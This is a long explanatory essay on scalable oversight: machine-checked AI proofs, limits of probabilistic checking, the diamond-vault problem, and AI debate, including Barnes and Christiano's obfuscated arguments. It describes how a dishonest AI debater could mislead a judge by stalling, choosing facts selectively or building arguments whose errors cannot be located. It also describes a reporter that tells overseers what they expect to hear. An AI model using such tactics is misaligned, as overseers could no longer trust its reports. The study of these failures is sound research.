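The dispute became more pressing on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and is closely linked to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. He told reporters that a printed version would be far too long for any human to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

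A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement rather than an easier one. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the exported proof. Lean does all its logical checking in a small piece of code called the kernel. Kernels have had bugs, but independently written versions are unlikely to have the same bug.

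People therefore now only have to confirm that a short statement means what they think it means, and that the checkers are sound. The proof can be as long as a computer can handle. The owner of the vault would like the same arrangement, with a claim in plain words, a huge argument behind it, and a dependable way to check the argument without following it.

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge himself does not yet understand all the arguments in the proof, and that researchers are trying to turn the code into shorter explanations that specialists could follow. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has posted a draft explanation of the methods. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as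 unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

### What computers have checked in OpenAI's manuscripts

OpenAI's mathematical papers are a more mixed case. On 6 October 2026 the company released 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error in one proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the company also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs.

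About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a figure that Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave at the end of November. For the others, readers have only the text, which OpenAI describes as raw research data that may contain faults. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. The quality of the writing also varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

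The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in complexity theory, and a proof that Riemann's function has no zeros in a region where his hypothesis also rules them out. Mathematicians had confirmed neither proof when International Business Times published *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings. The claim about zeros now follows from Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis, but the argument in OpenAI's manuscript could still be wrong.

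A Lean proof does not always verify the argument in the accompanying text. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they do not correspond. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different argument from the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who studied the paper to understand the certified proof would have been studying a different argument.

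A further result has neither kind of support in public. OpenAI says it has proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, is mathematically sound, but it has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of physicists considers it. Outsiders therefore cannot check the proof, however clear or careful it may be.

### Checking a proof by reading a few bits

Lean's checkers read every line of a proof, but in principle a checker could read almost none of it. If a proof of a million steps contains one bad step, someone who looks at three random steps will almost certainly miss it. But the author can rewrite the proof so that any error shows up in many places. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in the 1990s, shows that this is possible for every problem in NP, with an encoded proof only polynomially longer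 than the original. As *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* summarises the theorem, a checker then learns something useful about the whole proof by reading three bits at random places.

A simpler construction, with a much longer encoding, shows how an error can spread. It represents the proof as a string of bits, and the rule for each step as an equation that specifies whether some sum of bits and products of two bits is even or odd. A checker tosses a coin for each equation to decide whether to include it, then adds the included equations together. The total holds if every equation does, but if even one fails, the total fails with probability one half, because including or omitting that equation changes the outcome. The chance that twenty random totals all hold despite an error is about one in a million.

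Each total is a claim about whether one long sum is even or odd. The author supplies a table with the answer for every possible sum, and the checker looks up the one it needs. A dishonest author could fill the table with answers that don't all come from a single proof, so the checker tests whether entries agree, for instance whether the entries for two sums add up to the entry for their combined sum. Each of these tests also reads only a few bits. The table is exponentially longer than the proof. The difficult part of the PCP theorem is getting the same effect with an encoding of polynomial length.

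The theorem reduces how much the checker reads, but the author still has to find the whole proof and encode it. The theorem also assumes the checker knows the exact rule for every step.

### Why sampling fails for human judgement

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* considers an AI system that drafts a long legal contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. The contract is good if a careful person would approve every passage. The usual model of this person is a human-judgement oracle, a black box that answers single questions.

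The construction with random totals fails here. Whether an even or odd number of passages in a random selection would win approval is a definite fact, but the person cannot supply it by answering one question. With a million passages, they would have to judge about half a million. The author can offer a table of such facts, but the checker has no quick way to tell whether it matches the person's real opinions. If the checker instead asks about three random passages, the chance of finding a single bad one is three in a million.

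The same obstacle affects a related theorem, IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved around 1990. In an interactive proof, a polynomial-time checker asks random questions of one powerful, untrusted prover, with no opponent. Shamir showed that such a checker can verify the answer to any question in PSPACE. The method replaces yes-or-no formulas with polynomials, which have values at many more points. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so a prover who lies about one value has to defend a false polynomial, and the checker is likely to catch the lie at a random point. A black box answers only the original questions, so it doesn't provide values at the extra points.

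A program with little memory could test the claim that a person would say yes to each of 2⁵⁰ possible questions by asking them all in turn. Suppose a prover can also convince a checker of the claim when it is true, and the checker asks the person at most 10,000 of the questions. Then at least one question has a less than one in a hundred billion chance of being asked. If the person's answer to that question were no instead of yes, the claim would be false, but the prover could send the same messages as before, and the checker would almost always get the same answers and accept the claim.

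Richard Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that IP = PSPACE fails for almost every black box with random answers. A survey by Lance Fortnow from the same year examines how such theorems behave when programs may consult a black box. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* cites both works when it states that neither IP = PSPACE nor the PCP theorem holds in this setting. People do not answer at random, however, and someone who approves one clause will probably approve another that is nearly identical. A checker might exploit such regularities, but a guarantee based on them would first require an accurate description of them.

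A second debater, Bob, can avoid the difficulty in this example by naming the one question the person would answer with no. The judge then has to ask only that question.

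## Small fragments that support opposite verdicts

A single bad passage makes the legal contract bad, regardless of the rest. With most evidence, though, one fact may support a verdict until someone adds another that supports the opposite verdict. An evaluator who can read only a few facts therefore has to know whether they are the right ones. The forum thread about obfuscated knowledge was mainly about this difficulty.

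### The exchange about the vault

Ray began by adding debate to the vault. One AI barrister would give the owner evidence and reasoning for approving a plan, and another would argue against it. Ray expected debate to bring out compact knowledge, which fits into a short argument, but not obfuscated knowledge. Compact knowledge seemed to be enough for the vault, because the owner lacks one simple fact and would reject the plan on learning it. So Ray was puzzled that Christiano and colleagues did not treat debate as a solution, especially since Christiano had helped invent it.

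Ray considered two explanations. The researchers may have wanted to elicit obfuscated knowledge and chosen compact examples to keep the thought experiment simple. Or the opposing barrister might be able to attack a compact truth with an obfuscated argument, though Ray thought the owner could simply disbelieve any such argument.

Another commenter replied that the problem does concern obfuscated knowledge, partly because the predictor's model of the world may work "just because". The commenter also argued that, in theory, the owner may need only a polynomial-sized fragment of an exponential-sized computation to judge a situation. But no polynomial-sized proof shows that this fragment is the right one, and other fragments would lead the owner to other verdicts. The commenter used NP or PSPACE as the standard for non-obfuscated knowledge and concluded that the vault problem lies outside it.

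Suppose the owner reads the following true statements about the predicted night, one at a time.

| Fact the owner reads next | Owner's verdict so far |
|---|---|
| The camera shows the diamond all night. | Approve |
| At 2:10 a panel slides in front of the camera. | Reject |
| The panel is a dust cover that closes every night. | Approve |
| Tonight the cover has a photograph of the diamond on its inner side. | Reject |
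| A technician uses the photograph to adjust the lens. | Approve |
| At dawn the diamond is in a van outside the city. | Reject |

Anyone who controlled where the list stopped could get either verdict from the owner without telling a lie.

### Asking for facts and choosing them

Ray then asked whether the aim was just to give the owner some fragment that leads to the correct verdict, even if it is not the relevant one. If a screen hides a theft, would it be enough to show the owner something else that makes them disapprove? The commenter said no, explaining that the human asks for particular fragments and the model should report what those fragments actually were, for every polynomial-sized fragment the human knows how to ask for. This resolved the confusion, because Ray had been imagining a system that generates the fragments itself.

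In the table, an owner who stops after the second fact rightly rejects the plan, but would also reject it on every safe night for the same reason, since the cover always closes. A system that picks facts for their effect must also decide in advance which verdict the owner should reach, so the owner is trusting the system's choice.

Christiano and colleagues describe how the reporter, the part of the system that answers questions, could answer truthfully. The owner may think of the diamond's location in broad terms, such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor records what is at each point in space. The reporter could search these points for the diamond and give the owner's word for that place. They call a reporter that does this a direct translator. They worry that training may instead produce a human simulator, which predicts what a person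 would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so training on such cases may produce either one. When a screen hides a theft, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is still there.

Even with truthful answers, the owner has to think of the right questions. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The vault's operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer of similar intelligence thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that they were exploited, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. Everything the observer found was true, but the observer had not considered number 9. The observer could have checked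 all hundred, but the researchers note that the number of possible considerations is generally exponential.

### Decisive fragments

Nobody in the thread asked whether the fragment problem really puts the vault outside PSPACE. The analysis below is not theirs.

If there are true fragments for both verdicts, a single fragment proves nothing. The evaluator needs a fragment that the other side cannot overturn. Suppose each side may show at most *k* facts and the evaluator can read 2*k*. Let J(S) be the verdict that the evaluator reaches after reading a set S of true facts. We call S decisive for a verdict *v* if

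J(S ∪ T) = *v* for every T,

where T is any set of at most *k* true facts, including the empty set, and S ∪ T is the two sets together. In other words, no addition reverses the verdict.

Opposite verdicts cannot both have decisive fragments. If S were decisive for approval and T for rejection, an evaluator who read both would have to both approve and reject. This argument assumes that the verdict depends only on which facts the evaluator has read. People also respond to the order and framing of the facts, so the argument holds only approximately for them.

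The claim that approval has a decisive fragment has the form

∃S ∀T J(S ∪ T) = approve.

The question about door settings and robberies has the same form, so a debate can settle it with one statement from each side. Alice names S, and Bob replies with T.

Running the debate again with Bob first tests whether rejection has a decisive fragment. If either verdict has one, the debater arguing for that verdict wins in both orders. If neither does, whoever speaks second wins.

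The commenter's standard, "NP or PSPACE", therefore gives two different answers. The case is obfuscated by the NP standard, because the evaluator would have to rule out every possible T, and nobody knows a general way to do that with a short proof. It is not obfuscated by the PSPACE standard, because questions of the form "there exists, for all" lie inside PSPACE. Without a short proof that a fragment is the right one, the evaluator needs an opponent's help, but the knowledge is still within reach of debate.

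This conclusion depends on the evaluator being able to confirm any single fact. It also doesn't establish that the decisive verdict is correct. If an owner approves every plan regardless of the evidence, even the empty fragment is decisive for approval. A sensible owner can also reach the wrong verdict, because a decisive fragment only has to hold up against additions short enough to read. If it takes 3*k* facts to demonstrate a theft, there may be no reply of *k* facts that overturns a fragment wrongly suggesting the diamond is safe. If T could be any size, it could include every fact, and a decisive fragment would then always lead to the verdict a fully informed evaluator would reach, but nobody could read a T that large.

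### The vault with two debaters

In the table, Bob can win by naming the van. The owner wants to know where the diamond is at dawn, so no further truth about covers or lenses will change their mind. The earlier facts are reversible because they are only signs of what happened to the diamond. If the diamond had stayed, Alice could win with an equally short fragment, that the diamond is on its pedestal at dawn. So if the owner can confirm any single fact, Ray is right that the missing knowledge is compact, and one question is enough to get it.

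But the owner cannot confirm this fact. The judge in the debate about primes could check that 51 is divisible by 3, whereas the owner cannot see the van, and a dishonest Alice can say that the stone inside it is a replica. Debate can find the fact that matters, but the owner needs another reason to believe it. Christiano and colleagues suggest combining debate with a model that answers questions honestly, though for a different problem, in which a person has to choose who should make later decisions for them. Two AI systems could debate the choice, and each would support its predictions by questioning the model.

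The predictor may also have no record that corresponds to "the diamond is in the van". If the owner can only ask about things like the voltage on a particular wire, each fact is only indirect evidence of where the diamond is, and there may be no decisive fragment short enough to read. The commenter's pessimism fits this version of the vault better, at least if the debaters can only show fragments.

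### A debate that only reveals features

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a debate with this restriction. They describe a world as an endless list of features, *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The debaters are asked for the value of a function *f* of these features, which also lies between 0 and 1, so 1 can mean "yes" and 0 "no". Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed *N*. The judge can check any single feature, so a debater would gain nothing by lying about one, and Kovařík and Carey leave such lies out of the model.

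The judge knows how likely each possible world was beforehand and uses the features to estimate *f*. Debaters do better the closer the estimate is to their own answer and the further it is from their opponent's. One of them therefore tries to raise the estimate and the other to lower it. If the first speaker wants to raise it, optimal play leads to

max min max min … (the judge's estimate),

where each "max" or "min" is one debater's choice of a feature. This is the numerical counterpart of "there exists, for all, there exists, for all". If the first speaker wants to lower it, the maxima and minima swap places, and the result is at least as high, because speaking second is never a disadvantage. When a coin toss decides who speaks first, the debaters' best answers are exactly those between the two results, even if the true answer lies elsewhere.

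The debate gives the right answer if *f* depends on at most *N* features, because an honest debater can reveal them all without help. But Kovařík and Carey construct a question with *N* + 1 relevant features for which the error in the worst world is 1, the largest possible, and another such question for which the average error is ½.

To illustrate their examples with the vault, suppose the diamond is safe exactly when all twenty locks are shut, and they are. The judge initially thinks each lock is equally likely to be open or shut. If each debater may reveal ten features, the honest one can show ten shut locks. The judge then estimates the chance that the other ten are also shut at 1 in 1,024 and concludes that the diamond is not safe. The dishonest debater wins by talking about anything except the locks, and even an empty fragment is enough to secure the wrong verdict.

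But the dishonest debater could have won by pointing to one open lock, so not doing so is strong evidence that no lock is open. The judge overlooks this evidence because Kovařík and Carey assume for simplicity that the judge treats the features as if nobody had selected them. In the debate about primes, the judge could trust a single test because Bob had chosen it while trying to win. A judge who ignores selection cannot reason this way, so part of the failure comes from the judge and not from the small number of features.

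In another example, neither verdict has a decisive fragment. Twenty switches control one alarm, which is on when an odd number of them are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the judge's estimate stays at ½ until someone has revealed all twenty. Suppose instead that the judge thinks each switch has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being up, when in fact all of them are up. At first the judge puts the chance that the alarm is on at about 2%. This rises to about 98% when someone reveals one switch, falls back to about 2% after the second, and keeps alternating. The judge is confident each time and agrees with whoever revealed the last switch.

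A dishonest debater can also stall. In Kovařík and Carey's construction, the question includes an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix, which cancel out if both are present. Bob reveals a tunnel under the vault, and the judge's estimate that the diamond is safe drops to zero. Alice has to use her next turn to reveal that the tunnel is flooded. If every problem takes three facts to answer, Bob can raise new ones faster than Alice can answer them, and the judge runs out of patience before Alice reaches her own evidence.

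Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order of the speakers makes a large difference to who does well, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. This test would catch the switches but miss the locks, where the judge reaches the same wrong verdict in both orders.

### Evidence that adds up

Debate works better in this model when each fact is independent evidence. Every fact then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, whatever the judge has already heard. In logarithms,

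final log-odds = initial log-odds + the sum of the strengths of the facts.

Each debater shows their strongest facts, and the order of speaking makes no difference.

The judge can still be wrong. Suppose the odds that the diamond is safe start out even. Alice has three facts that multiply the odds by 10, 10 and 2, and Bob has four that each divide them by 5. If each debater can show only two facts, the judge ends at 100 to 25, or 4 to 1 that the diamond is safe. All seven facts together would give 200 to 625, or about 3 to 1 that it is not. The judge is wrong because the two facts Bob didn't show are worth a factor of 25, while the one Alice didn't show is worth only a factor of 2.

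A judge can see this danger if the debaters show their strongest facts first. None of Bob's remaining facts can then divide the odds by more than 5. If the judge knows that at most seven facts bear on the question, at most three are left, and in the worst case they would bring the odds down to 4 to 125. The four facts the judge has read are therefore not decisive. If the odds had favored Alice by more than 125 to 1, the judge could have stopped with a justified verdict. Kovařík and Carey use the same kind of bound to end debates early.

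They also prove a limit on the error for questions in which each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. Suppose all the features together can change the answer by at most *L*, and each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature. After *N* statements from each side, the error is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. With 100 statements each, that is less than a thousandth of *L*. Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates have independent evidence or features that matter less and less. The evidence about a burglary often has neither property, since one fact can change the meaning of another, as the dust cover did.

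### Claims about what the judge has not seen

Kovařík and Carey think debate may depend on something their model leaves out, the ability to make broad claims that an opponent can test. They imagine a judge who can inspect only one pixel of a picture. One debater says a brown patch in the middle is a dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. The debaters make more and more specific claims until they disagree about the colour of one pixel, which the judge then inspects.

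Claims like these solve both the lock and the switch examples. Alice says that all twenty locks are shut, and Bob has to name an open one. For the switches, they can repeatedly halve the row, as they did the range of numbers in the debate about primes, with Alice saying whether the number of switches that are up in each half is odd or even. After at most five rounds they are arguing about one switch, and the judge looks only at that one, although no fragment of fewer than twenty switches would have settled the question. So the knowledge may be non-obfuscated even when no decisive fragment is short enough to read, provided the debaters can describe the parts that the judge does not see.

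### Debaters who cannot search everything

Real debaters, unlike Kovařík and Carey's, have to search for the best facts to reveal. If a computation contains 2⁵⁰ facts, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to choose ten of them. Alice may miss the set that would win, or Bob may miss the one addition that would overturn hers. The judge can infer that no good reply exists if an ideal Bob has none, but a limited Bob may be in the same position as the observer who checked vulnerabilities 12, 90 and 17.

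Bob may have an advantage over that observer if he can use what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues argue that if someone tampers with the camera through vulnerability 9, and the predictor correctly forecasts a normal-looking video, the predictor must have identified the vulnerability. A debater with access to this knowledge could name vulnerability 9 without searching. This helps to expose a theft, because the prediction depends on a particular act of tampering. If the diamond is safe, there is no tampering to find. An owner who cannot confirm directly that the diamond is on its pedestal then has to rely on Bob reporting no tampering, which is weaker evidence the less thoroughly he searched.

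## Arguments in which nobody can find the error

Bob may be unable to find the error in Alice's argument even when he knows there is one. This happened when researchers at OpenAI tested debate on people. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in December 2020 and called these arguments obfuscated. Ray had such arguments in mind when distinguishing compact knowledge from obfuscated knowledge about a year later.

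### Debates about physics puzzles

In these tests, people stood in for AI systems. Debaters who knew physics well argued before judges who knew little. Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require understanding but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because the floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into almost exactly that much. The researchers wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed what the spring did but none of the debaters could explain why.

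One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Team members and paid contractors took these roles, and in at least one debate Barnes played both sides. In August 2020 she posted *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, which offered $30 an hour to people to train as honest debaters and also sought people to try to break the rules. She planned to start with a few of these testers and, if the rules held up, to recruit more or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

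Finding good judges took several attempts. Workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks, rushed, and those from Positly, a similar service, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team then accepted only people who answered all five questions of a critical reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. In 2019 the team had set a target for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. They set it that high because they wanted honest debaters to have a clear advantage, which a small statistical gain would not have shown.

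Early debates fell short of this, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. Debaters could write whatever they liked, and dishonest ones dodged questions or changed the subject. So the team introduced rules requiring each side to make a few short claims supporting its answer and object to the other side's claims. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, and whoever won the last and narrowest dispute won the debate.

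In the 2020 version, a debater had to give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. Barnes explained why in an interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is will win those points back on reaching it, while a dishonest debater with no mistake to find only loses points.

Another rule used a logarithmic score for the debaters' probabilities, to discourage exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, but the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge preferred whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater would win 98 times in 100. Under a logarithmic score, the exaggeration gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, so the dishonest debater does worse on average.

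These rules dealt with several dishonest tactics, but not with one the team had met in 2019. In a debate about two pipes that squirt water, Barnes was sure that without friction both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Yet when she took the dishonest side, she could argue that one jet would go further by using Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but couldn't say where the error was when she took the honest side. A judge might have accepted the simpler argument about perpetual motion. But the team wanted debates to be decided by one very small claim, because a judge who doesn't know a field cannot easily weigh two large arguments.

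Barnes and Christiano thought that a dishonest debater could do something similar for every physics question they were studying. But they gave no success rates, and Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the claim. The team had written a number of such arguments and looked them over. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors, Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically. The claim is therefore the informed opinion of people who ran many debates. Barnes added that AI systems might be able to use the tactic even if people are not naturally good at it.

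### A number that must have factors

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If an odd number N is prime, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 cannot be prime, but the calculation does not reveal that 91 is 7 × 13. For RSA-2048, a laptop can do the same calculation, which takes a few thousand multiplications, in well under a second. Nobody had published the factors when Barnes and Christiano wrote.

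Suppose Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. Bob replies with a test like the one just described and a proof that the test is reliable. So he knows that at least one of Alice's two claims is false, but he can't say which. If he could always tell which half of a range contains a factor, he could keep halving the range until he found it.

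Bob won the debate about counting primes because he knew which of Alice's two counts was wrong, but here he has to guess. A composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of RSA-2048 has 1,024 binary digits, so he would have to guess right about 1,024 times in a row. He will almost certainly end up at a number that is not a factor. The judge divides RSA-2048 by it, finds a remainder, and sees that Alice's final claim is true.

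Alice's case is an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false. Only a few of the many small claims supporting it are wrong, and neither knows which ones. A factor would be an NP witness, since one division would confirm it. Bob can show that this witness exists, but he can't produce it.

Alice can also copy Bob's reply by saying that the proof of his test contains an error but she doesn't know where it is. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this would work, because the two arguments look so different. Bob might convince the judge that checking his proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. Alice's failure to find an error would then be good evidence that there is none, whereas Bob's failure to find a factor gives almost no evidence about whether one exists. Barnes similarly noted in a 2025 comment that mathematical concepts let both debaters judge quickly whether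 a proposed lemma is correct. In less familiar fields, a judge may not know what an honest debater should be able to find.

### Why a true argument can look the same

Now suppose Alice is right and has a long argument in which every step is necessary. Bob says it contains an error that he can't find. The judge hears the same debate as before.

| | Alice's conclusion is false | Alice's conclusion is true |
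|---|---|---|
| Alice's position | The argument is sound | The argument is sound |
| Bob's position | There is an error, but he can't locate it | There is an error, but he can't locate it |
| Result of checking one step | Almost always correct | Always correct |

Long arguments of this kind are fragile. If an argument has 1,024 steps, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is only about 36%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, a judge would have to be about 99.995% sure of each step. So if Bob says that each step has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and Alice says that it has none, the judge can hardly detect the difference, but it determines whether the whole argument is likely to be right.

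The honest arguments about physics had this weakness. Barnes and Christiano describe one that already had about 30 statements with less than half of it written out. The two sides' confidence in any single statement differed by at most about 100% to 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano consider that unreasonable to expect. In another honest argument, about three icebergs, they had reached a final step in only one branch after more than 20 statements. They thought the honest debater would probably lose if one particular statement decided the debate, because its author hadn't considered which quotations from Wikipedia would support it.

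The judge can't reliably identify an obfuscated argument by its length or complexity, since honest arguments can also be long and complex. Obfuscated arguments usually differ from the reasoning that led the debater to a belief, but so do many honest ones. For example, an expert may reach an answer by instinct and then need a much longer argument to justify it to a layperson. Even mathematicians, who check arguments for a living, have accepted faulty ones for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890.

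One reader suggested that when Bob suspects an argument is obfuscated, he should start a debate about whether it is. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but worried that Bob might have only a feeling as evidence. Someone who has solved many physics problems may sense that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, but be unable to prove it to the judge. She told Filan that she might be suspicious of a needlessly mechanical argument when an argument about energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

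Ray proposed that the vault's owner disbelieve any argument that seems obfuscated. This protects the owner from being fooled by one. It does no harm when the truth has a short argument that the owner can check completely, because the owner can accept that argument and ignore the long attack on it. But the owner would also reject a truth that has only a long and fragile argument. The argument that the diamond is safe may well be long and fragile, because it has to rule out so many ways of stealing the diamond. An owner who follows Ray's rule strictly might reject every plan whose safety takes a long argument to establish, including the good ones.

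Theorists call a procedure sound if it never accepts a false claim and complete if it accepts every true one. Ray's rule helps with soundness but sacrifices completeness. In her 2025 comment, Barnes wrote that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness, because a judge could avoid being deceived by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Nobody knew how to ignore those arguments and still accept the honest ones.

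### How many steps to check

If the debaters can't tell the judge where to look, the judge can still check steps at random. Whether this works depends on how many steps are wrong.

An argument tree that branches in two at each of ten levels ends in 1,024 small claims, or leaves. If exactly one leaf is wrong, a debate that follows a random path has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it, and each further level halves that chance. When there are more errors, each random choice between two halves misses about half of those remaining, so a debate with many more rounds than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors will probably find none. A judge who instead went through the 1,024 leaves one by one would have to check 973 of them to have a 95% chance of finding a single error.

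Checks that find no error provide little reassurance either. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one wrong leaf. After checking 100 random leaves and finding them all correct, the judge should raise the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to only about 53%.

More common errors are far easier to find. If a fraction *f* of the steps in a very long argument is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in *k* random checks is 1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*. A 95% chance requires roughly 3/*f* checks, however long the argument is.

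| Share of steps that are wrong | Random checks needed to find one with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A judge can therefore trust an argument after a modest number of checks if it could fail only by containing many errors. Suppose Alice has 32 independent lines of evidence, each with 32 steps and each sufficient on its own. The total is again 1,024 steps, but if her conclusion is false, every line must contain at least one error, so at least 32 steps are wrong. A judge who checks 95 random steps then has a 95% chance of finding an error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, when debaters cannot reliably locate errors, judges can trust only arguments that are small enough to search for a single error or robust enough to hold despite a few.

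The logarithmic score does not remove this limit. If Alice exaggerates her confidence in each of the 1,024 leaves, her average score falls, but almost all of the loss comes from the one debate in 1,024 that reaches the bad leaf. In the other 1,023, she scores slightly higher than she would have without exaggerating. Barnes and Christiano remark that developers who could run enough debates to notice the difference could just as well have both debaters write out their arguments in full and let a program trained to imitate a human judge check every step.

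### What debaters with limited computation can establish

Irving and colleagues showed that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, and cross-examination extended this to NEXP, but both results assume debaters with unlimited computation. Barnes and Christiano expected debaters to have limited computation, but hoped that AI systems could find clever representations that let them solve some problems whose human-readable solutions are exponentially long. A debater could then unpack only the part of the representation that the judge needs. They came to think this was too optimistic. If the honest debater's computation is limited, they argue, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the same amount of computation could verify. For debaters that work in polynomial time, these are the conclusions in MA.

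MA is short for Merlin–Arthur and comes from games that the computer scientist László Babai developed. Merlin, who has unlimited power, sends a message, and Arthur, who has only an ordinary computer and some coins to toss, decides whether to believe it. *Complexity Class of the Week* (2002) gives a formal definition. A set of yes-or-no questions is in MA if there are a polynomial-time program M, which may toss coins, and a polynomial *p* such that for every question *x*, where |*x*| is its length:

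- if the answer is yes, some message *w* of length *p*(|*x*|) makes M accept with a probability of at least 2/3;
- if the answer is no, every message of that length makes M accept with a probability of at most 1/3.

The exact thresholds don't matter, because Arthur can repeat the check with new coin tosses. *Another proof that BPP ⊆ PH (and more)* uses an equivalent version in which Arthur always accepts a good message and, if the claim is false, accepts any given message at most half the time.

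MA contains NP, which is the special case in which Arthur tosses no coins. Many theorists expect the two classes to be equal. MA also lies inside Σ₂P, the class for debates with one statement from each side. So with polynomial-time debaters, the long exchanges that were supposed to take the judge up to PSPACE can establish no more than one written argument and some random checks could.

A reader suggested that each debater begin by writing out a complete argument in language the judge understands. The other could then quote any passage and object that it lacks support, and its author would have to quote the sentences that support it. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagines people would run debates in practice. But the debaters must have time to write the whole argument, so its size can be at most polynomial.

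Even MA somewhat overstates what real debaters can do, because Merlin can always find a convincing message if one exists. A factor of RSA-2048 would convince Arthur immediately, but a debater with limited computation may never find one.

Debate could still help with arguments that are too long for a person to read. If a training run includes a million debates and one of an argument's 1,024 leaves is wrong, random paths would reach the error about a thousand times, often enough for dishonest debaters to learn that the argument is risky. If the argument has 2⁴⁰ leaves, the chance of reaching the error even once in that run is about one in a million. Barnes and Christiano therefore expect that the arguments people can verify may have to be small compared with the computation used in training. They believe that many important decisions have no argument that is small or robust enough.

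They acknowledge that a limit stated in complexity classes may seem academic, but they think it caused serious trouble in their debates between people. A physicist can be justifiably 90% confident about many questions, but for far fewer of them could the physicist write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The physicist's concepts shorten the reasoning, much as abbreviations shortened the pigeonhole proof. Without those concepts, the argument becomes long, and the physicist may no longer recognise an error in it.

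The same difficulty affects iterated amplification, a related proposal in which an AI system learns to answer a hard question by dividing it into smaller ones and passing these to copies of an earlier model. A division might include a subquestion that the model can't answer. Barnes wrote that people can't always tell a bad division, which produces a wrong answer, from a good one without going through the entire tree of subquestions.

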